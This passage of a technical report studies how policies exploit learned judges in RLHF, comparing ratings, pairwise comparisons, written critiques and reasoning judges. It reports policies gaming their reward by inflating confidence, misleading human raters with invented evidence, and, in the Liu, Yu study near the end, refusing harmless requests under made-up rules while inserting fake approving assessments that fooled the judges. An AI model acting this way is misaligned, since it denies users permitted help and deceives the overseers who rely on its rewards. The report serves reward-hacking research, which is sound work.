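A single gold judge is the natural choice for drawing the curves because it gives one consistent scale and can score millions of responses. But the training judge learns from the gold judge's labels and can inherit its mistakes. When both overrate the same response, the proxy and gold rewards rise together, and the curves don't show the exploitation. Choosing a gold judge from another model family helps somewhat. Liu, Yu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen3 model as their gold judge because they were training Qwen3 models as judges.

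Despite that precaution, one of their policies learned to fool both the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark. Both judges are OpenAI models, so the result does not show whether a more varied set of judges would have detected the problem. The researchers found it by reading the responses.

A panel of models from several companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, is a better check. If three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad responses, and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%. Real judges share some errors because they learn from similar text, so the benefit is smaller. The panel is most useful when it did not help produce the training labels. If the gold judge's curve keeps rising after the panel's starts to fall, the policy has probably begun to exploit the gold judge too.

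Human checks cost the most, and small samples are imprecise. With 200 paired comparisons and no ties, the margin of error on a win rate is about seven percentage points, which is too wide to trace a curve but narrow enough to detect a collapse. Human checks are therefore best used at a few points on each curve, such as the start, the peak and the end. Raters should read some responses in full as well as vote, because votes alone may not reveal a new exploit.

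### Six formats in simulated control tasks

Metz and colleagues compared more formats than any other study discussed here, though not on language models. They used ten control tasks: six involved making simulated bodies run, walk, hop or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. The software for each task computes the true reward, so the gold reward was exact. From it, and from expert policies trained on it, they simulated six formats:

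- ratings from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour;
- comparisons between two stretches, leaving out near-ties;
- demonstrations, which show an expert policy's behaviour;
- corrections, which show an expert doing better from the same starting point;
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions;
- descriptive preferences, which compare two of these clusters.

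They generated 10,000 labels in each format, trained a separate judge on each set, and trained policies against the judges. Policies trained with other formats often did as well as or better than those trained with comparisons. The two descriptive formats generally did best, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. In three tasks, some formats produced policies as good as the experts. In others, including swimming, every format produced policies that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

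The advantage of descriptions may come more from the simulation than from the format. Each rating gave one coarse number for up to 50 steps, while the 10,000 descriptions together summarized every recorded step and gave nearly exact rewards. The number of labels was equal, but the descriptions contained more information and would probably take people more effort to provide. Metz and colleagues concede that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

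They also tested sensitivity to noise by corrupting the rewards behind the labels. The judges trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But the policies were often surprisingly robust, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise kept the judge from overweighting small differences. Their noise mostly reversed comparisons between segments of similar quality, and they note that it may understate real annotators' mistakes.

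Metz and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained with it. On the humanoid task, policies came close to expert performance even though the judges' scores correlated poorly with the true reward. On the four-legged "ant" task, the correlation was high but the policies were mediocre. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that judges with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. If that were true across formats, a quick accuracy test could replace the whole procedure, but the humanoid and ant results suggest that it can't.

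In language models, too, a less accurate judge can produce a better policy. *AIR* (2025) used two judges to choose training pairs for a policy. One scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, and the other scored 84.0. The lower-scoring judge produced the better policy, by 1.4 points on average. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the policy's quality depends on the judge's accuracy among the best responses, which an overall average can hide.

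Finally, Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from all six formats. The average did as well as the best single format on a running task, but no better than a typical one on a walking task. Giving more weight to the more confident judges did not remove such failures. Earlier trials on the running task suggest that one cause is corrections, the weakest format on its own. Including corrections tended to lower a combination's performance, while every pair without them beat both of its members. These trials also rescaled each judge's scores before averaging, so that no judge dominated simply because its numbers were larger.

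The study measured how well a policy learns from each format, but did not plot the true reward against KL distance. A control policy also cannot write remarks to persuade its judge. The results are good evidence against assuming comparisons are always best, but they don't show which formats would be hardest for a language model to exploit.

### Evidence from language models

A search for this report found no study that compares several formats on language models at equal labelling cost and measures overoptimization for each. Several studies make part of this comparison.

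Wu and colleagues came closest to equalizing cost between formats, paying annotators $1.65 per question for either span labels or comparisons. When annotators judged overall quality, they preferred the policy trained on span labels in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins against 49, a margin that chance could easily produce. The policy was a small model by current standards, and the study does not plot gold reward against KL distance.

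*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) repeated the contrast on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It favoured span labels and found that they took little more effort than ordinary comparisons. For each method, though, the researchers tested the version of the policy that had done best on separate validation data. That is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it compares the formats near their peaks and leaves out any later decline in performance.

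Liu, Yu and colleagues covered more formats, using a gold judge's scores, comparisons and rubrics to train smaller judges. Adding rubrics raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies still exploited it severely. Policies also exploited a judge that compared responses in pairs and gave its verdict without reasoning first. The experiment did not match training time across formats. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare the responses in each group with one another. The plots show results by training step, and the same number of steps can correspond to very different KL distances under different judges.

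*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots gold reward against KL distance. It compares a judge trained on comparisons with a combined judge, which averages the first judge's score with that of another judge trained on ratings of several qualities. The combined judge did well in reinforcement learning but worse than the comparison judge alone in best-of-n sampling, apparently because the rating judge was weak. The combined judge also had more labels, since it used the ratings in addition to the comparisons. The result is still a good reason to test each format under both kinds of optimization.

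Wang, Bukharin and colleagues matched the prompts and responses most carefully. Judges trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for plain comparisons and 92.7 for comparisons that recorded how strong the preference was. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with many different starting models and also found that ratings did better, but by much less when the starting model was strong. Results from comparing formats on only one judge model may therefore not hold for another model, even before a policy starts to exploit the judge.

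## Ratings and pairwise comparisons: length and confidence

In the tests by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, ratings produced slightly more accurate judges than plain comparisons did, but that does not show which format makes the reward harder to inflate. Two of the easiest ways for a policy to inflate its reward are to sound more certain and to write more, and either can work even if the answer is no better.

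### How each format fails

A rater who sees a single answer has nothing to check it against. If the answer of 31 pictures is shown alone, neatly set out and confidently stated, a hurried rater may give it 6 out of 7. If it is shown next to an answer of 41, the same rater can see that at least one of the two is wrong and has a reason to redo the sum.

A second answer helps a rater less when both are equally good. If both reach 41 and one opens with "Without a doubt", a rater who has to choose has little besides the opening to base the choice on. With a 1–7 scale, the rater could give both a 7.

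Rounding can make ratings look more robust than they are. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.2 to the score a judge would give any answer, and the judge then rounds to a whole number. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, the tone raises the rating of only one answer in five. But if the judge compares two otherwise equal answers using the unrounded scores, the confident one wins every time. The bias is the same size in both cases, and because a fifth of the rated answers gain a whole point, the average rating still rises by 0.2. A developer who inspects a few ratings can miss the bias, but training on thousands of them can still reward the confident tone.

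### How confident wording affects people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told language models to write cautiously, assertively or in their usual tone. They asked crowdworkers to look facts up and mark factual errors in the answers, and carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Tone requested | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
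|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less to get wrong. Asking crowdworkers specifically about factual errors, which is more detailed feedback than an overall rating, didn't stop the tone from influencing their judgments.

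Overall ratings, which came from other people, also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). That figure is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers at a time but had them rate each one separately. The study is good evidence that confidence inflates absolute judgments, but we can't tell from it whether comparisons would have done better.

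### How often the two formats disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1–7 ratings and pairwise choices for the same answers. They turned each pair of ratings into a preference, or a tie if the ratings were equal, and compared it with the direct choice. The two differed in about 59% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

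Most of these disagreements involved a tie. Among the human judgments, the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner in 27.5% of pairs, and the reverse happened in 17.5%. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. One person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

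Comparisons may be less noisy than ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795, against 0.697 from ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. But closer agreement doesn't show that comparisons resist exploitation, since raters who all fall for a confident tone will also agree with one another.

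The choice of format also affects which policy looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one judge on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often people preferred the chosen answers to those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison judge improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating judge by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the comparison judge improved it by 4.3 points and the rating judge by 5.0. The comparison judge therefore had a large lead only when people evaluated answers in the format it was trained on.

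### Restyling a weak answer

Tripathi and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two formats. They took pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. In one example, the correct answer is that 38 people boarded a bus at the terminal. The original answer gives 15, and the assertive rewrite describes 15 as indisputable.

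The three styles were almost equally effective, reversing between 34.9% and 35.5% of pairwise choices on average and between 9.0% and 9.7% of the preferences implied by absolute scores. Larger judges did not reverse their choices consistently less often than smaller ones. The two with 3 billion parameters reversed 33% and 38% of their choices, and the two with 70 billion or more reversed 38% and 32%.

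A second experiment used answers of known quality. Each prompt had three formatting instructions that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges' only task was to assess whether the answers followed them. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores in 85–93% of cases. When the judges compared the same answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, though the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to choose the restyled answer.

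The researchers then changed one answer so that it broke one, two or three of the instructions and sounded more assertive. The assertive tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons when the answer broke one or two instructions, but it hardly affected absolute scores. This is the best evidence in favour of ratings, because one answer really was worse and the scores still reflected that.

Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. The models rose considerably when the ranking was based on pairwise comparisons, but much less when it was based on scores.

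The formats differ less clearly in how length alone affects them. The wordy rewrites reversed far more comparisons than scores, but they also used more technical language, so length may not explain the whole difference. Hosking and colleagues found that people's ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive, so using ratings does not remove the effect of length. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers in either format, perhaps because they capped every answer at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words.

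### Whether ratings resist distraction or miss differences

A judge that gives every answer the same score can't be swayed by length or confidence, but its scores don't help choose between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how much information ties hide. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs.

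In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked the favoured answer in 78.5% of these pairs, with accuracy ranging from 66% when the answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart. Some of the ties were therefore between answers of very different quality. Tripathi and colleagues were right to count ties as correct when the answers were equally good, but giving tied scores is a serious weakness when one answer is better.

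Ties also give less protection in training than they seem to. Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted scores like those of Liu, Yu and colleagues. Such scores rarely tie exactly without rounding, and GRPO enlarges small differences. If seven answers in a group score 6.0 and an eighth scores 6.1 because of its tone, the eighth gets the same advantage as a single accepted answer among seven rejected ones.

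The 35% figure also needs a baseline, because judges' verdicts sometimes change even when the answers don't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, shuffling the order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and on the least stable question 56% did. The answers were very close in quality, and the models' own scores for them differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average. Tripathi and colleagues probably had less noise of this kind, because they read the judges' probabilities directly and combined both orders. A neutral paraphrase of the losing answer would be a better baseline, since any rewriting can change a close verdict.

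There is also some evidence against ratings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that earlier research found comparisons more biased towards wordiness and tone, but single scores easier to fool with answers designed to attack the judge. A policy in training is probably somewhere between these cases. It doesn't design attacks deliberately, but unlike a fixed set of rewrites, it adapts to whatever raises the reward.

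*The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was meant to look better. The judge picked the right answer in 46% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 42% when it compared them. That gap is about 12 pairs and could easily be chance, and guessing would have been right half the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when the judge assessed each answer separately before comparing them, which suggests a developer may be able to combine the two formats.

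### What happens to confidence in training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested judges by adding a random confidence score to the end of an answer, high in one copy and low in another. The judges consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad.

They then trained policies against judges that had learned from comparisons. In one version, some training prompts included a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10. After training, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the Llama policy got 77.5% of questions right and had a calibration error of 22.2 points. These add up to almost 100, as they would if the policy gave nearly full confidence on every question.

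The sum was between 98.8 and 100 on all six tests in which this policy answered without reasoning first, compared with 87 to 99 for the starting model. Policies trained without the confidence prompts did not deteriorate as consistently. For Llama, calibration error fell in nine of 12 tests, partly because accuracy rose. The judge's bias seems to have done the most damage when the prompts had the policy state its confidence as a number, which it could inflate.

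One of two repairs that Leng and colleagues found was to give the judge extra comparisons between copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. The confident copy won if the answer was good, and the hesitant copy won if it was bad. Calibration error on the common-sense test fell to 12.1 points with no real loss of accuracy. So comparisons can teach a judge to penalize misplaced confidence, as long as the answers in each pair differ only in confidence.

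The other repair removed the stated confidence before judging and then adjusted the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the judge's score for the answer alone, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer one point above average and subtracts 0.8 for an answer one point below. This adjustment reduced the calibration error further, to 4.6 points. However, the formula treats the judge's score as a measure of correctness, so if the judge overrates a fluent wrong answer, the policy gets a bonus for stating high confidence in it.

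Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined whether training also makes a policy better at convincing people. They used two judges to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One judge was trained on people's evaluations of individual answers with their arguments, which are close to ratings. The other was trained on pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. People then had three minutes per question to decide whether the policy's answers were correct.

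| Result of training | Judge trained on evaluations of single answers | Judge trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| People's overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

After the policy was trained, its answers were barely more accurate in either case, but people accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong ones, with almost no difference between formats. This isn't a clean comparison of formats because the judges learned from different people and different tasks. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the 9% figure from fixed rewrites, since people in this test judged one answer at a time and the trained policy fooled them much more often than the original model had.

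Wen and colleagues found that, besides sounding confident, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When they rewarded correct answers directly, the policy misled people far less, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause. They did not test whether finer-grained feedback would help. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against both 0–9 scores and pairwise judges, and their results appear in the next section.

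Current evidence suggests that ratings are harder to inflate than pairwise comparisons when only an answer's style changes, but we shouldn't expect this to hold during training.

### How to check for inflation

One sign of inflation is that answers sound more certain while accuracy stays flat. Developers can track this by scoring the assertiveness of wrong answers separately. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained a model to do this scoring, using 800 texts that people had rated for assertiveness. They also found that language models often write assertively when their internal certainty is low, so a high score is normal and the warning sign is an increase during training. If the policy states its confidence as a number, developers can check more easily by grouping answers by stated confidence and seeing how many in each group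 are correct.

With ratings, another warning sign is a large share of answers near the top of the scale. About 80% of the answers Bansal and colleagues collected were above the midpoint before any judge selected among them. When nearly every answer gets a 6 or a 7, the remaining differences are more likely to come from style. With comparisons, the equivalent warning sign is a rising win rate against a fixed set of answers without any improvement on questions that have an answer key.

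Before training, developers can repeat the restyling test on their own judge by taking answers known to be wrong, making one copy more assertive and another a neutral paraphrase, and comparing how often each changes the verdict. Each comparison needs to be run several times, with the answers shown in both orders. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 votes was needed, on average, to match the verdict of 50 votes with 95% probability. After training, developers can evaluate the policy with both ratings and pairwise comparisons, since the format used for training may make the policy look better than it is.

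Developers who read only a few answers can be misled in the same way as raters. A better test is to give people wrong answers from before and after training, without saying which is which, and count how many of each they accept. Asking them to look for specific errors before giving an overall rating should help a little, since Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings then followed the reported errors more closely. But their crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, so whoever selects the test answers needs an answer key or enough time to check every claim.

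## Written critiques and judges that reason before scoring

A confident tone can sway a rater who only has to give a score. A written critique must name a fault, and a reader can check whether the fault is there. In training, though, the critic is usually a model that developers also train with rewards. The critic earns reward for finding faults, so it may invent some. The policy earns reward for satisfying the critic, so it may hide the faults in its text or persuade the critic to ignore them.

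### Training a critic on inserted bugs

In an early attempt to build a critic that people could trust, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Its critiques quote passages of the code and comment on each one.

People struggle to grade such critiques. A contractor may not know whether an obscure claim about a software library is true, and may not notice a serious bug that the critique missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the code in ChatGPT's answers, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

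The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the inserted bug, missed any other severe problem, contained a nitpick and contained a fake problem, and on how concise and how good overall it was. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and then trained the critic to score well on it, so the critic was also a policy that could exploit its reward model.

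Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the bug. CriticGPT also caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. However, CriticGPT nitpicked and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. It did so less often than ChatGPT, and the rate fell further when a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique, mostly by deleting comments.

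Invented bugs can affect the rewards a policy eventually receives. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the same study, acknowledges that people sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a nonexistent problem. This complicates one of the study's more impressive results. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique found a fault that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Some of the gap exists because the critic had picked out the more suspicious answers, but some raters may also have believed an invented fault.

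Results were less encouraging in a test with known answers. McAleese and colleagues gave people two solutions to a hard programming problem and asked them to pick the one that passed all its tests. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The problems were hard enough that the critic often couldn't find the bug either.

### Precision and recall

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The trade-off is between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real faults it finds.

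Suppose a program has exactly one serious bug, and a critic can think of five candidates. Their chances of being the real bug are 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The critic reports the most likely one first.

| Claims in the critique | Recall | Precision | Invented bugs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 27% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 90% | 18% | 4.1 |

A critic that earned reward only for catching the bug would do best by making all five claims every time. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems were meant to discourage this, but they could work only if raters could recognize a fake problem.

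The researchers found a way to adjust the balance without retraining the critic. They repeatedly forced it to quote another passage and comment on it, which produced 28 critiques of different lengths for each answer. They then chose the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages.

A larger m favours longer critiques. The four settings McAleese and colleagues tested produced between two and five quoted passages on average, and the settings that favoured longer critiques produced more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than any of these settings at the same level of thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best policy, because testing this would have required collecting a separate set of training data for each one.

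Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In the example above, suppose catching a real bug is worth 10 points, checking any claim subtracts 1, and a false alarm subtracts another 1. The first claim is then worth 3.5 points, the second 0.2 and the third −0.9, so the critic should stop after two. If a false alarm subtracts 3 points instead of 1, the second claim is worth −1.4 and the critic should stop after one.

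Trębacz and colleagues argue that engineers and training runs need different reviewers. Engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so precision comes first. For training, they accept an over-sensitive judge. This makes sense if false alarms lower every response's score equally, since that doesn't change the advantages in GRPO. It works less well if the judge penalizes correct but unusual solutions more than conventional ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a policy may respond to the training judge by writing overly cautious or stylized code.

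### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

More recent studies reward a critic based on how well a model does after acting on its advice. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a critic reads a solution to a programming problem, a second model revises the solution, and the critic earns reward if the revision passes the tests. The second model does not change during training, so only the critic can improve.

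Before any revision, 7.88% of the solutions passed. The percentages in this table are shares of all solutions.

| Critic | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Passing after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After fine-tuning on example critiques | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

If a model breaks a correct solution after reading a critique, this suggests that the critique invented a fault, because the model has little reason to change working code unless a problem is reported. Fine-tuning on examples made the critic's advice better at fixing wrong solutions, but following it broke 38% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 11%. The critic's advice also fixed more wrong solutions, so the critic had not simply become more reluctant to report problems.

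This reward can leave some invented faults unpenalized. If a critique reports a fault that isn't there and the second model ignores it or makes a harmless change, the tests still pass and the critic gets full reward. The method discourages invented faults that lead to harmful changes, but a developer who wants to use the critique to judge the original answer needs the critic to avoid harmless ones too.

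The result also depends on how the reward treats answers that were already right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics for mathematics with several versions of the reward. When they rewarded any correct final answer, the critic became too conservative. It seldom led the second model to spoil a correct answer, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. When they gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a right one right, the critic became too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. Each critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

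Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second rewards it for the revised answer and, to a lesser extent, for the verdict, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the first-stage critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems, this critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for Xie and colleagues' method. The revised answers were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.9%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage of a smaller model's training lowered its verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the improvement, and reports deeper and more useful critiques than fine-tuning alone produces.

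All these methods need a way to check the final answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which trains a code critic, reports no reward hacking and suggests that the link to real test results may explain this. It also warns that critics that start out adversarial need further study. Open-ended tasks have no tests, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique by how often the revised answers beat the original in a comparison. The method therefore works on more tasks, but the critic can exploit the judge that compares the answers. If the judge prefers long or confident answers, a critic could earn reward by always asking for more detail and a firmer tone.

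### Right verdicts with invented reasons

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't ensure that the reasons are correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this loophole while training a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts had graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned

1 − |its grade − the experts' grade|.

If experts graded a proof 0.5 because it missed a case, a verifier that also gave 0.5 but blamed a nonexistent algebra mistake would receive full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and whether they justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with invented reasons no longer received full reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate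 as before.

However, the meta-verifier both supplied the proxy reward and measured this improvement, so some of the gain could come from analyses that merely score well with it. Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs automatically, and their quality checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, which is somewhat reassuring.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models reject invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. Experts recorded the errors in 888 proofs written by language models. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and explained their verdicts. Accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct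 rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

They also trained their own verifier in two ways. The version rewarded only for its verdict caught 67.3% of invalid proofs in a held-out set. The version also rewarded for its explanation caught 72.1%, with no loss on valid proofs. The set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most, but it suggests that checking the reasons improves the verdicts as well.

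Nitpicking is still common in strong models. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in this benchmark, 94 of them for things like a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation. Training data may be one cause. When Kong and colleagues added more expert-checked proofs, most of them flawed, their verifier's accuracy on valid proofs fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair flawed proofs and added the repaired versions as correct examples, and accuracy on valid proofs rose to 81.4%. CriticGPT also trained mostly on buggy code, which may have given it too little practice at recognizing correct code.

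Instructions can also make a verifier less strict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tells its verifier to fail a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, not for style, brevity or missing rigour. If a suspected error is ambiguous, the solution passes. This protects correct solutions when the verifier invents faults, but a policy could exploit the leniency by making its errors hard to identify.

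### Judges that score without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of how a policy exploits a judge that explains its scores. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, labelled about 164,000 responses to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

One set of judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave a score without writing any reasoning. Policies exploited all of them. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold reward rose for a while and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. The policy still exploited the largest judge when training included a KL penalty, at all four strengths tested.

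They then had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge while training both the judge and the policies. Without fine-tuning, the rubric raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, the rubric added only about two points, and policies still exploited the judge. The judge gave one overall score without writing anything first, so this tests rubrics as extra guidance, not rubrics with a separate score for each criterion.

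### Judges that reason first

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of judges to write out their reasoning before giving a score. They first trained these judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the gold judge's. The reinforcement learning mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed output.

With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold reward no longer fell. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, until the policies received very high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. From the reward curves alone, overoptimization would appear to be solved.

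The researchers then read the responses, most closely those of the Llama policy, which had learned to refuse ordinary, harmless requests. In all of the more than 100 responses they inspected, the policy invented a rule against the request and added text that posed as an independent assessment and approved of the refusal. In an example they give, the gold judge accepts the invented rule as real in its written reasoning and concludes that refusing was correct. Writing out its reasoning did not protect the judge here, because the reasoning started from a false claim in the response.

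The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about responses crafted to win a high score, and markers showed where each response began and ended. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this pattern specifically, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's, the policy scored 89.6%. Although it is a small model, it beat Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and came just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions, but a tuned Llama model nearly nine times its size scored 8.2%.

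### Which features of the judge mattered

Reasoning alone did not produce this result. The researchers varied how much the judge wrote and how it had learned to reason. The table shows the outcomes as scored by the gold judge, which rates the deceptive refusals as good responses.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold reward of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls sharply |
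| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest-reasoning judge on average |
| 8B, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, trained on the same long reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Stays low, as with judges that don't reason |
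| 4B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Stays low, as with judges that don't reason |

Agreement with the gold judge does not explain the differences. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, yet the policies trained with the smaller judge ended with far higher gold rewards. The two 4-billion-parameter judges in the table differ by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes, so accuracy on fixed data again did not predict the result of training.

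Longer reasoning helped, but the judges that wrote more also agreed more with the gold judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The judge's size also mattered. Policies still exploited a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, though less severely than the version without reasoning.

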